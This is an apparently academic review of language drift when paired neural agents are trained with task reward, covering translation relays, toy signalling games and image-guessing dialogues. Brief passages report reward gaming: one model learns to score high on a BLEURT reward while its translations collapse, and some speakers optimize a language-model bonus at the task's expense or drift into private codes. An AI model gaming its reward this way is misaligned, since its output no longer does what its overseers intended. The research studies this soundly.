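Gradient ascent on $J$ changes $s$ at a rate proportional to $\ell-\tfrac12$ and $\ell$ at a rate proportional to $s-\tfrac12$. Each agent therefore moves towards English if its partner uses English more than half the time, and away from it if less than half. The two rates add up to a multiple of $s+\ell-1$, so $s+\ell$ moves further from 1. If it starts below 1, both numbers end at 0 and the agents use a perfectly swapped code.

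Suppose a listener obeys English 60% of the time and a speaker uses it correctly only 30% of the time. The sum is 0.9, which is less than 1, so the listener abandons its original English meanings while the success rate rises from 46% to 100%. If both agents start above 50%, they never drift in this model. The result explains how a poor speaker can make a better listener drift, but not how two competent agents could drift.

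The theorem's second half adds a reversed task, in which the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Each task has its own speaker, but both speakers share one listener. Let $s'$ be the probability that the reversed task's speaker sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, which are the wrong messages for that task. Then $\ell$ changes at a rate proportional to $s-s'$. If the speakers start out identical, this difference is zero, so their effects on the listener initially cancel. When $\ell$ is above one half, both speakers get more reward by using English, so $s$ rises and $s'$ falls. This makes $s-s'$ positive, which moves the listener further towards English. Jacob and colleagues prove that a listener that starts above one half never drifts under these conditions, however badly the speakers begin.

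Even with a shared listener, the team can still earn full reward on both tasks using the swapped code, if the listener reverses both messages and both speakers adapt. But a listener that mostly understands English no longer drifts into that code. This result depends on the assumption that the speakers are identical. Because the tasks are opposites, two speakers with the same habits cannot both be misusing the words. If each speaker instead started out using English correctly only 30% of the time in its own task, the same equations would carry a listener that understood English correctly 60% of the time into the swapped code. The proof also assumes infinitely small learning steps, no sampling noise, and agents that always treat the two messages as opposites.

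To test the idea on a harder problem, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a speaker network gives instructions and a listener network builds and moves units. They first trained both networks on 76,045 human instructions and the actions that followed, then rewarded them for winning. They trained one listener on the original rules only and another on three versions of the game, each with its own speaker. The versions differed in which units were strong against which others.

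The researchers then paired each listener with a speaker that only imitated people. In the original game, the listener trained on three versions won 60.7% of its matches with this speaker, and the listener trained on one version won 48.4%. But the three-version listener had also won more often with its own speaker, 76.5% against 65.7%, so changing the speaker lowered the two listeners' win rates by similar amounts, 16 and 17 points. The three-version listener had also played three times as many games in total. When the single-version listener received that much training too, it won 59.2% of its matches with the imitating speaker, close to the other's 60.7%. In three further versions of the game, with speakers trained for those versions, it trailed by 2 to 4 points after the same amount of training.

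The direct check of word meanings gives stronger support. The summed probability of building the wrong unit was 2.98 for the listener trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three. Jacob and colleagues don't give this sum for the listener before reward training, so part of each figure may be error that was already there. They also noticed that some words shifted more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen in the original game, so a listener that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" tends to win more often. Here reward favours the wrong meaning, rather than being indifferent between meanings as in the relabelling argument.

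### What toy codes leave out

Lu and colleagues warn that it would be "premature to draw too many conclusions" from their Lewis game, because it lacks ambiguous words and a realistic distribution of word frequencies. Both omissions affect measurement. In the toy language, every value has one correct word, so any other word is an error. In English, a speaker that switches from "girl" to "child" may have drifted or chosen a good synonym, and a word such as "bat" can have two unrelated meanings. A language score that compares words with a single correct message cannot handle either case.

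A few English words are very common and most are rare, but the toy objects contain each value equally often, so the agents practice each word about equally. In a real language, rare words have few human examples, so reward training fills in their meanings arbitrarily. An average score over all words could stay high even if many rare words changed meaning.

The toy messages also have a fixed length and almost no grammar, and the listener has no context beyond the message. Such games can therefore show semantic drift but provide little evidence of structural or pragmatic drift.

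Colour naming is a step closer to human language, because people's colour words cover ranges of shades rather than single values. In *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025), a speaker and a listener separately learn human colour words from examples, then train together with REINFORCE to pick out a target colour. *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) measures how far the words move from human usage after the same two stages. It finds that a speaker with many listeners tends to drift more than a speaker with few, even though its colour categories become more regular, with fewer gaps in the range of shades each word covers.

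## The French–English–German translation relay

Researchers can check every word of a toy language because they wrote the language themselves. They can't check English this way, but they can compare a message with a human caption that describes the same scene. In their 2019 study, Lee and colleagues had one network translate French into English and a second translate that English into German. They rewarded the pair only for the German and compared the intermediate English with human captions.

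### How a round works

The first network is the speaker and the second is the listener. Suppose the speaker receives the French caption "un enfant assis sur un rocher" (a child sitting on a rock). It writes an English message, and the listener reads that message without seeing the French. The program then computes how probable the listener finds the correct German caption, "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen". The speaker's reward is the logarithm of this probability:

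$$R=\log p_B(g\mid m)=\sum_{t}\log p_B(g_t\mid g_1,\dots,g_{t-1},m)$$

Here $m$ is the English message, $g$ is the correct German sentence with words $g_1, g_2$ and so on, and $p_B$ is the listener's probability. If the listener gives each of ten German words a probability of 0.5, the reward is about −6.9. A message that raises each probability to 0.6 increases the reward to about −5.1. The speaker can gain from any change that makes a German word easier to predict, whatever the change does to the English.

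Lee and colleagues trained the speaker with REINFORCE. They subtracted a baseline from the reward, which a small extra network predicted from the message so far, and added a bonus for varied word choices to keep the speaker trying new messages. The listener learned in the same rounds by ordinary supervised training, with the speaker's message as its input and the correct German as its target. As a joint listener, it could learn any consistent use of English words. The speaker also had a lot of freedom, since it could choose from about 20,000 words and word fragments at each position, which allows about $4\times10^{51}$ different messages of twelve units.

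Before the game began, both networks were trained on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, the speaker on French–English pairs and the listener on English–German pairs. On held-out talks, the speaker scored 34.05 BLEU and the listener 21.94.

The game itself used Multi30k, a set of about 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. Elliott, Barrault and colleagues (2017) report in *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation and Multilingual Image Description* that the English captions are the originals. Professional translators translated them into German, and twelve crowd workers translated them into French while looking at the photograph and a rough machine translation. The training part has 29,000 captions in each language. Lee and colleagues gave the speaker the French captions and the listener the German ones, and set aside the English captions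 to measure the messages.

### Measuring each step, and capping the length

In the relay, the photograph fixes the content of the messages, so its English captions can serve as references for them. Negotiation games have no such references, because the right offer depends on the agent's strategy. The BLEU score of the German output measures task success, and a fall in the BLEU score of the English messages measures drift. Lee and colleagues also tracked the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the messages.

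In the first runs, the speaker's messages were too long to score meaningfully. The speaker ends a message by choosing a special end marker, but nothing in the reward encouraged it to do so, and it tended to keep repeating the same word. The listener learned where to stop from its German targets.

Surplus words lower a message's BLEU score by reducing its precision. If a speaker perfectly reproduced the twelve-word caption "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table" and then added "table" twelve more times, its score would fall from 100 to about 46, even though the message still contained the whole caption. Lee and colleagues therefore limited each message to the length of the French sentence, so that they could treat a falling score as a sign that the words had moved away from English.

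The cap also removed part of the drift they were studying, since endless repetition is a departure from English. The relay's figures therefore describe drift among agents that could not ramble. In a later run, Lu and colleagues found that the cap slowed the drift but did not stop it.

### What the reward did to the English

Lee and colleagues compared agents trained on the reward alone with agents whose speaker also received one or two extra terms:

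$$R=\log p_B(g\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(i\mid m)$$

The second term, the syntactic constraint, comes from a language model. The third term, the semantic constraint or image grounding, comes from an image ranker that compares the message with the photograph $i$. The weights $\beta_{LM}$ and $\beta_G$ set the strength of these two terms, and a weight of zero removes the corresponding term.

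For the conditions with a trained speaker, the table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The language model in these rows was trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Condition | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents as pretrained on talks | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, reward only | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
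| Reward and image grounding | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
| Reward and language model | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| Reward, language model and image grounding | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| One network translating French to German directly | – | 30.73 |

Training on the reward alone raised the German score by 8 points but cut the English score by more than half, to 12.38. For comparison, *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) reported a score of 16.77 for a crude method that replaced each French word in Multi30k captions with an English one from an automatically built dictionary and kept the French word order.

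Most of the gain in German came without any drift. Training only the listener, with the speaker frozen so that its English could not change, raised the German score from 16.30 to 22.37. Training the speaker as well added only about 2 points, not much more than the standard deviation between runs, and lowered the English score by nearly 15. Lee and colleagues also gave the untrained listener several alternative English translations of each caption at once. This raised the German score by less than a point, so learning about captions evidently helped the listener more than a wider choice of wordings did.

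They did not run the opposite control, with a frozen listener and a trained speaker, so the results cannot show how much of the drift depended on the listener adapting to it.

The agents trained with the extra terms did better at German than the agents trained on reward alone, even though those terms have nothing to do with German. If drifted English had been an efficient code, keeping the speaker closer to English should have lowered the task score. Lee and colleagues suggest that the terms helped by narrowing the search. A speaker with a huge number of possible messages and one score per sentence to guide it can easily settle on a poor code, while ordinary English is a fairly good code that both agents have already partly learned. The standard deviation of the German score across runs fell from 1.48 to 0.12 when the researchers added the language model, which fits this explanation. Sullivan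 and Koller later proved that limiting a language model's drift also limits the highest reward it can reach, but their theorem concerns the best possible model, and the relay's reward-only agents were well short of that.

### Four language models

The size of the language model's effect depended on its training data. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on captions from MS COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs with English descriptions written by people, and with a model trained on all three sources.

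| Language model's training text | English BLEU without grounding | English BLEU with grounding | German BLEU without grounding | German BLEU with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText103 | 21.63 | 23.65 | 26.88 | 27.87 |
| MS COCO captions | 25.05 | 26.24 | 27.66 | 27.86 |
| Flickr30k captions | 24.85 | 25.99 | 27.60 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 24.75 | 27.67 | 28.08 |

Grounding raised the English score with every language model, by 2 points with WikiText103 and by a little over 1 point with the others. With only three runs per condition, none of these differences is reliable on its own. Lee and colleagues tested the English messages sentence by sentence and found a difference significant at the 2% level for all four language models. But they tested only the run with the median German score in each condition, so the result shows that those particular speakers differed and is weaker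 evidence of what new runs would give. The agreement across four language models is better evidence that grounding raises the score.

It is less certain that the images were responsible. The ranker was trained on Flickr30k, the collection from which Multi30k was made, so part of its benefit could have come from exposure to the kind of English used in the human references. Lee and colleagues' combined language model provides a partial check, because it was also trained on Flickr30k captions and grounding still added 1.15 points. Without grounding, that model did worse than the two trained only on captions, probably because the Wikipedia text outweighed the captions in its training data.

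### Better likelihood, worse English

The two measures of the English, NLL and BLEU, gave conflicting results about which speaker had drifted more. With the reward alone, NLL rose sharply early in training and BLEU fell, both signs of drift. But the speaker with only the language-model term ended with a slightly better NLL and a lower BLEU score than the speaker that also had image grounding. Ranking these two speakers by NLL alone would therefore put the wrong one closer to the human captions.

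This happened partly because the language-model term rewards what NLL measures. The model used to compute the NLL curves was trained on WikiText103, as was the language model in the main comparison, so a speaker trained to score well under that language model will naturally get a good NLL too.

Because every extra word lowers a message's log-probability, the language-model term can also reward a speaker for omitting details. Suppose the language model gives "black" a probability of 0.01 after "in a", and "jacket" is equally likely with or without it. Writing "in a jacket" instead of "in a black jacket" then improves the language-model term by about 4.6. The speaker gains by dropping the colour unless doing so worsens the listener's German by more than the weighted improvement. An image ranker rewards keeping the colour, because it helps to tell one photograph from another.

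One of Lee and colleagues' examples, the man at the table, follows this pattern. The speaker with only the language-model term wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and two stray quotation marks. The grounded speaker wrote "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table". Giving the language-model reward after every word instead of once per sentence made performance worse. The researchers suspect that the speaker then optimized for that reward at the expense of the translation.

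Counts by part of speech show more systematically what the language-model term restored. Lee and colleagues measured how often the speaker produced the same word as the English reference for each part of speech, using the talks held back from pretraining.

| Condition | "to" | Full stop | Articles and other determiners | Nouns | Verbs | Adjectives | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
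| With language model | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| With language model and grounding | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The language-model term restored function words and punctuation, but it left nouns, verbs and adverbs almost unchanged and made adjectives worse. This suggests that much of its nine-point BLEU gain came from improved form. Grounding recovered the adjectives and improved the verbs, which convey the content of a scene.

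The task may explain why the reward-only speaker neglects grammatical words. A listener that has learned the usual wording of German captions can supply "auf dem" or "ein" by itself, but it cannot infer on its own whether the caption is about a table or a horse. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that passing on content matters most for the reward, so grammar gets lost. They do not report these counts for the pretrained speaker, and all three speakers had already switched from talks to captions when the counts were made, so the table compares conditions but does not show how much each speaker lost from its starting point. The counts also treat synonyms as misses.

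### "Table table table"

For the old man in the black jacket, the speaker trained on reward alone wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The listener produced "ein älterer mann in einem schwarzen hemd schaut auf den tisch", which means "an older man in a black shirt is looking at the table". The German includes a man and a shirt, although the message contains neither "man" nor any item of clothing.

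Lu and colleagues cite this message as a case of semantic drift in which "an old teaching" means "an old man". But the listener may simply have guessed. In captions, someone old and dressed in black is quite likely to be a man. The man in the reference wears a jacket, so the listener got the garment wrong, and that also looks like a guess. We cannot tell from one sentence whether "teaching" had acquired a new meaning or had become noise that the listener ignored.

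In a second caption, the listener lost information that the speaker had sent. The reward-only message about a football player talking to a coach was a jumble of repeated words, but it included "coach". The listener turned the coach into a second player, in a red jersey. So drift can also damage communication within the trained pair, which may be one reason the reward-only agents scored lower than the others in German.

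The grounded speaker's version, "a football player in white and red talking to a coach", is clear English that Lee and colleagues call flawless. On its own, it would score only about 53 BLEU against the human caption, because the caption has "red and white" and "is talking". The French sentence also specifies American football, which the English original does not. A speaker that faithfully translated "américain" would lose points for a word that belongs in the translation. The listener wrote "fußballspieler", a soccer player, where the German reference has "footballspieler". Such mismatches affect all conditions and partly average out over a thousand captions, but because of them a small gap in English BLEU may not reflect a difference in meaning.

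### Changed word frequencies

Repetition was common enough to show up in counts over the whole set of development captions.

| Source of the English | Different tokens in all captions | Different tokens per caption | Share of a caption's tokens that are different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 3,046 | 11.9 | 0.91 |
| Pretrained speaker | 2,867 | 12.0 | 0.87 |
| Reward only | 3,197 | 9.2 | 0.65 |
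| With language model | 2,438 | 10.9 | 0.78 |
| With language model and grounding | 2,550 | 10.7 | 0.84 |

A token here is a word or a fragment of one. The reward-only speaker used more distinct tokens overall than the human captions did, but each of its messages contained fewer distinct tokens and more repeats. It also used common words less often and rare words more often than is normal in English. Lee and colleagues think this is because frequent words do little to distinguish one caption from another.

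The language-model term changed the distribution in the opposite direction, making common tokens too common and shrinking the vocabulary. Quotation marks, which are near the bottom of the twenty most frequent tokens in the human English, rose to second place. They are frequent in the text used to train language models but rare in captions, so the speaker had picked up a pattern from that text that had no use in describing photographs.

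The grounded speaker's word frequencies came closest to the pretrained speaker's, but its vocabulary on captions was about 11% smaller than before the game. Its fairly high BLEU score would not have revealed this loss. The individual messages read well, and the missing words are noticeable only in a count across many messages.

### "Punk" for "child"

The clearest case of a changed meaning came from one of the reward-only models. For the child on the rock, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced the German caption exactly. For a toddler eating a snack at a table, the speaker wrote "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The listener translated this as a child sitting at a table and reading a book, so only the activity was wrong.

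Lee and colleagues then found 35 development captions whose English reference contained "child". The model used "punk" in 15 of them. Nothing in the training data links the two words, so the agents must have established the connection during the game. This kind of relabelling can occur with a joint listener, and here it appeared in agents that had started with a large English vocabulary.

A repeated substitution is much stronger evidence than a single one like "teaching". If the speaker had just become careless, it should have replaced "child" with many different words, and the listener would have had no reason to translate "punk" as "kind". The example also combines two kinds of drift. The sentences around "punk" had lost their grammar, which makes the error easier to notice than a swap in fluent English.

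BLEU cannot distinguish such a swap from a random error or a synonym such as "kid", because it counts them all as wrong words. Someone found the 15 cases by reading the messages. Lee and colleagues do not say how many other words had changed meaning. They saw a few similar swaps with the language-model term alone and none when grounding was added, but they did not search systematically, so these observations cannot give a rate.

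### Small networks, captions and a change of domain

The relay used small networks even by 2019 standards. Each translator was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one token at a time, with a single layer of 256 units. Lee and colleagues expected their findings to apply generally to text generators trained with policy gradients, but they tested only one architecture on one task. The speaker was also a mediocre translator of captions before the game started, and a stronger one would have had fewer mistakes for the game to amplify.

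Captions are a narrow sample of English. *CUNI System for the WMT17 Multimodal Translation Task* (2017) points out that most sentences in Multi30k have a simple subject, a present-tense verb, a simple object and a place, as in "Two dogs are running on a beach." The captions contain no questions or promises, the messages have no earlier conversation to depend on, and no people acted on them. The relay therefore shows structural and semantic drift but does not test pragmatic drift.

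The change from talks to captions makes the English scores harder to interpret. *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* reports a score of 50.77 for a French–English system trained on Multi30k's own sentence pairs, while Lee and colleagues' pretrained speaker scored 27.18. The comparison is rough because the systems differ in design, but much of the gap must come from the speaker never having seen captions. The speaker can therefore gain points over its initial 27.18 by learning the style of captions while losing points by drifting, and the table shows only the net change. The higher scores with language models trained on captions may come as much from learning that style better as from drifting less.

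For the same reason, the grounded speaker's return to 26.24, with a language model trained on MS COCO, does not prove that it kept its original English. It could have adopted some caption vocabulary and lost some meanings about equally. The reward-only speaker's fall to 12.38 is much too large for this to explain, and if that speaker picked up any caption style during the game, its real loss was greater than 15 points.

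Later runs of the relay kept both datasets. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) suggest that the different word frequencies in talks and captions may have caused a sudden collapse in English scores late in training.

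## Do the measures move together? Later runs of the relay

In the first relay experiment, one of two speakers had drifted more by NLL and the other by BLEU. Lu and colleagues ran the French–English–German game again in 2020 and added image retrieval as a third measure. They trained the speaker with the Gumbel estimator instead of REINFORCE, which Lee and colleagues had used, and repeated each condition five times.

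### Three scores for the same English

The table gives the averages at the point in training where the German was best. The last column is retrieval accuracy among 20 photographs (guessing would give 5%). In the rows with human examples, the agents also kept training on the translated talks from their first stage, and the weight sets how much those examples counted relative to the task.

| Condition | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL | Right image (%) |
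|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents as pretrained | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Speaker frozen, listener trained | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| Reward only, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9 |
| Reward and human examples, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6 |
| Reward and human examples, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
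| Reward and human examples, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

With reward alone, all three measures of the English got much worse. The NLL values are too low to be totals for whole captions, so they must be averages per token. That means the language model's perplexity rose from about 12 to about 200, where a perplexity of 12 is the uncertainty of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Retrieval fell by more than half.

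The paper's text and table give somewhat different results for these runs. For reward alone, the text reports a gain of 11.32 German points and a loss of 10.2 English points, but the English loss calculated from the table is 14.9. For the frozen speaker, the text reports a gain of 5.3, while the gain calculated from the table is 6.3. The text may describe a different moment in training, but Lu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

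Training the speaker as well as the listener raised the German score by about 5 points here, compared with about 2 in the 2019 experiment. This gain did not depend on drift, since with human examples at weight 1 the pair scored just as high in German and the English stayed intact.

### What the length cap repaired

Lu and colleagues write that capping message length limited the drift, with English BLEU falling by only 6.0 points. The cap helped some measures much more than others. It prevented about 60% of the BLEU loss and 75% of the retrieval accuracy loss seen in the uncapped run, but only 10% of the worsening in NLL.

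The extra full stops in the sample messages may explain this. Without a cap, the speaker tended to end its messages with a string of them, as in "a nice baby smiles of another child" followed by six. Surplus tokens lower BLEU, and they may also make a ranker trained on normal captions less accurate. Removing them could therefore improve both scores without correcting "smiles of another child". If so, part of the fall in retrieval under reward alone came from the form of the messages rather than from changed meanings.

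Which speaker does better, the capped one or the one given a small set of human examples, also depends on the measure. The capped speaker had better BLEU (23.41 against 19.16) and retrieval (18.9% against 13.6%), but clearly worse NLL (5.04 against 4.05). A researcher who tracked only NLL would have picked the speaker whose messages fitted the pictures less well.

### More fluent, no more accurate

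In seeded iterated learning, a copy of the speaker trains on the game's reward for a few thousand steps, and the original speaker then imitates the copy's sentences for a few hundred steps. The next copy starts from this updated speaker. The imitation phase is kept short and is meant to pass on the regular patterns in the copy's language but not the odd ones.

Under this method, NLL improved by 11% according to the paper's text, or 14% according to its table, while retrieval stayed flat. The imitation step explains at least part of the improvement. In most rounds, the speaker had a better NLL after imitating the copy than the copy itself had, so imitation made the sentences more predictable. The imitation step didn't use the photographs, so it couldn't check whether the sentences were true. The language model used to compute NLL had also learned from image captions, so a speaker first trained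 on talks could improve its score by sounding more like a caption.

Some of the resulting sentences are readable but wrong. For a man and a woman fishing at the beach, the speaker wrote that they were "going to the beach". For a woman playing "her violin", it wrote "his violin", although the pretrained speaker had used the correct pronoun. An error like that barely raises NLL.

Not every such error is drift. Before any training on reward, the pretrained speaker described a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man named after a rock man". Training on reward also sometimes improved the content. The pretrained speaker wrote that a man "conducted an old race car", leaving out that the car was red. After training on reward alone, the speaker wrote "a man drives a old race of red race", which has the right verb and the colour but worse grammar. These are a few selected examples, but they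 show that structure can get worse while content improves in the same sentence.

The flat retrieval score is also weak evidence that meaning was preserved. Even with the pretrained speaker's messages, the ranker picked the right photograph only about one time in five, and a ranker this unreliable could miss many small changes in meaning. Lu and colleagues don't report its score on the human captions, so we don't know how well it can do with perfect English.

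Lu and colleagues also had people compare the speakers' messages. Judges preferred the pretrained speaker to the one trained on reward alone in 75% of comparisons when they saw the French sentence and 84% when they did not. They were less consistent about seeded iterated learning. Judges who saw the French preferred its messages to the pretrained speaker's 60% of the time, but judges who saw only the English preferred the pretrained speaker's 59% of the time. The second result conflicts with the NLL scores, by which the messages from seeded iterated learning were more fluent. Lu and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive, since there were only 315 judgments with the French and 638 without, spread over ten pairings.

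### Stopping the protection

Lu and colleagues then used seeded iterated learning to test where drift comes from. They ran it for 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and then switched to ordinary training on reward. In each case, the English score began to drop sharply as soon as they switched, while the German score kept rising.

Lu and colleagues conclude that drift does not depend on an unstable starting point. The continuing pressure of the task reward seems to produce it, even in a pair that already communicates well in English. If drift were only a brief effect of pairing two agents that had never worked together, or of moving from talks to captions, 60,000 steps of successful practice should have removed most of it.

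This goes beyond the simplest theory, Jacob and colleagues' model with two messages, in which agents that mostly use English correctly never drift. Unlike the model, the relay includes rare words that the speaker never learned well and grammatical words that the listener doesn't need. Lu and colleagues noticed that the speaker trained on reward alone invented strings such as "cfighting" and "acacgame" when it needed a rare word, and that some drift on rare words remained even with protection.

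The listener kept learning throughout the test, so the result does not separate the effect of the reward from that of co-adaptation. Separating them would take another run in which the listener is frozen when the protection stops.

### Would the speaker still write what people write?

In their follow-up on supervised seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues added a measure that reverses the roles of the speaker and the human text. The new measure, RealNLL, takes the human translation $e_k$ of each French sentence $f_k$ and asks how probable the trained speaker $s$ finds it:

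$$\mathrm{RealNLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log s(e_k\mid f_k)$$

RealNLL and ordinary NLL can diverge when a speaker's range narrows. Suppose people call a garment a "jacket" half the time and a "coat" the other half, and a speaker drifts from that same split to writing "jacket" 99% of the time. A language model that assigns both words equal probability gives the speaker's choices the same NLL as before, 0.69. But the RealNLL rises from 0.69 to 2.31, because the speaker now assigns "coat" a probability of only 1%.

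Seeded iterated learning kept English BLEU high, but its RealNLL was much worse than that of a speaker trained on reward and human examples together. Its messages stayed close to the references while the speaker became worse at predicting what people write. A loss of variety would explain this, though Lu and colleagues do not test that directly.

The English BLEU of the speaker with human examples instead held up for about 150,000 steps and then reproducibly collapsed, so an evaluation at 100,000 steps would have missed the failure. A larger weight on the human examples delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

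To look for a warning sign, Lu and colleagues compared the gradient from the task with the gradient from the human examples. The cosine between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, hovered around zero early in training and began to turn negative when the English collapsed. The timing fits their idea that training on the talks conflicted with training on the captions, but they say the exact mechanism is unclear. Combining human examples with seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse and gave the best English BLEU, with a RealNLL between those of each method alone.

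### A replication with little drift

In the 2022 workshop paper *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the relay and found far less drift under reward alone.

| Reward-only run | English BLEU before | English BLEU after | Change in German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 27.2 | 12.4 | +8.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 29.4 | 14.5 | +11.4 |
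| Noukhovitch and colleagues | 32.6 | 30.0 | +12.3 |

They calculated BLEU with different software, so the scores are not comparable across studies, but the software can hardly explain a loss of 2.6 points in one study and nearly 15 in the others. Their main explanation is that the earlier runs continued after the German had stopped improving, and that the extra training only added drift. They set their learning rates so that the sum of the English and German scores peaked at around 40,000 steps, where they stopped training.

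That choice favours a low figure, because it uses the English score to decide when to measure the English score. Length alone may not explain the gap, since Lu and colleagues' table already takes each run at its best German score. The new speaker also started out better, scoring 38.5 on held-out talks compared with 34.1 for Lee and colleagues' speaker and 32.2 for Lu and colleagues', so it may have had fewer badly learned words for the game to distort. Small differences in the training code could also matter, and nobody has tested these explanations separately.

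Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of seeded iterated learning, even after working with its inventors for many months. In their runs, it lost 4.9 points of English BLEU, more than training on reward alone did. The finding that NLL improved while retrieval stayed flat therefore comes from only one group's implementation. They report only BLEU, so their replication does not show whether the three measures diverge in other implementations.

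Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested the trained listener by giving it the human English captions in place of the speaker's messages and scoring its German. They found no general decline, and the listener trained under reward alone did better on human English than one trained with a frozen speaker. A listener that had swapped the meanings of English words, as in the toy codes, should have done worse. But the speaker had barely drifted in these runs, so the listener had little private code to learn, and its growing familiarity with German captions could have hidden some losses. The same test would be more informative on a speaker and listener that had drifted by 15 points.

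### Relays with modern models

Nobody appears to have published a run of the French–English–German relay with modern pretrained models in 2025 or 2026. The nearest experiment is in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026), where a pretrained model translated English into another language and back, and was rewarded only for how well the final English matched the original.

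Here the intermediate language improved. Its overlap with human translations rose in all six languages tested, as measured by chrF++, a metric related to BLEU that counts shared sequences of characters. In the smaller of two models, the gains ranged from 0.9 points for Bhojpuri to 4.5 for Dyula. Likelihood under separate language models rose in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri. Drift did not appear, possibly because the model translated some of these languages poorly at first, one network did both translations, and a KL penalty kept it close to an earlier version of itself.

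The choice of reward also mattered. When Attia and Fikri rewarded the final English with BLEURT, a neural network trained to judge how similar two sentences are, the model quickly learned to get high BLEURT scores while its translations into Central Aymara collapsed.

In a looser variant of the relay, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to describe a vector of another model's internal activity in English, and a second to reconstruct the vector from the description. The reward depended on the reconstruction and did not require readable text, but pretraining on summaries and a KL penalty kept the descriptions readable. The descriptions were sometimes false. For example, the description for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

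Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the second model used the words in their ordinary sense. They took a description produced while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme about a rabbit, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the second model turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to Claude's internal activity made it write about a mouse instead, though this worked only about half the time. If "mouse" had acquired an unrelated private meaning, the edit should not have had this effect.

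## Image-guessing dialogues between two trained agents

In the translation relay, the French sentence determines what each English message should convey, but in a dialogue the agents also choose what to talk about. A questioner trained on reward may stop asking about hair colour because the answers don't help it, while every word it uses keeps its old meaning. Two games in which one agent questions another about a photograph produced many such changes, and researchers have had trouble distinguishing them from drift.

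### GuessWhich

Das and colleagues built the game now called GuessWhich alongside their toy world of 64 images. The answerer sees a photograph, and the questioner sees only a one-sentence caption, such as "A couple of people in the snow on skis." The questioner asks ten questions, and the answerer replies to each in free English. After every reply, the questioner estimates the photograph's features, a long list of numbers that an image-recognition network computes from the picture.

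Both agents receive the same reward after each round, equal to the improvement in that estimate:

$$r_t=\lVert y-\hat y_{t-1}\rVert^2-\lVert y-\hat y_t\rVert^2$$

Here $y$ stands for the true features and $\hat y_t$ for the estimate after round $t$. If the squared distance is 10 before the first question, 8 after the first answer and 9 after the second, the rewards are 2 and −1. Over a whole conversation the intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on the first estimate, made from the caption, and the last:

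$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}r_t=\lVert y-\hat y_0\rVert^2-\lVert y-\hat y_{10}\rVert^2$$

Das and colleagues trained the agents on a separate reward for each exchange because the total does not distinguish good exchanges from bad ones. As a result, a question earns no reward for making a better one possible later. The reward also does not depend on the wording, as in the toy codes.

The agents first learned from VisDial, a collection of human conversations about 68,000 photographs, each with ten questions and answers. In the first pass through the data after this stage, the agents still imitated people for the first nine rounds of each conversation and trained on reward in the tenth. Each later pass switched one more round from imitation to reward, until reward covered all ten. This gradual schedule was meant to prevent a single bad question from disrupting the rest of the conversation. By the end,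 however, the agents no longer imitated the human text that had kept them using English.

To score the agents, Das and colleagues sorted about 9,500 test photographs by their distance from the questioner's estimate and computed the percentile rank of the right one, which is the share that lay further away. After ten rounds, reward training had raised this rank by more than 3 points. The pair trained only on human conversations improved for two or three rounds and then got worse, although it had more information to work with. Freezing any one of the questioner, the answerer, or the part of the questioner that turns the conversation into an estimate gave worse results than training the pair in full, so some of the gain probably came from better estimation rather than better conversation.

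### Fewer loops, bolder answers

Das and colleagues observed that the imitating questioner often got stuck on one question. It asked five times in ten questions whether the skiers were wearing goggles. The reward-trained questioner also repeated itself, but usually with other questions in between. For the same picture, it alternated between trees and buildings, asking about each three times. Both questioners asked only six different questions about the skiers, so reward training spaced out the repeats in this dialogue without reducing them. It did reduce them in other samples. For example, the imitating questioner asked about a tennis player's shirt seven times, while the reward-trained one repeated only a question about his glasses.

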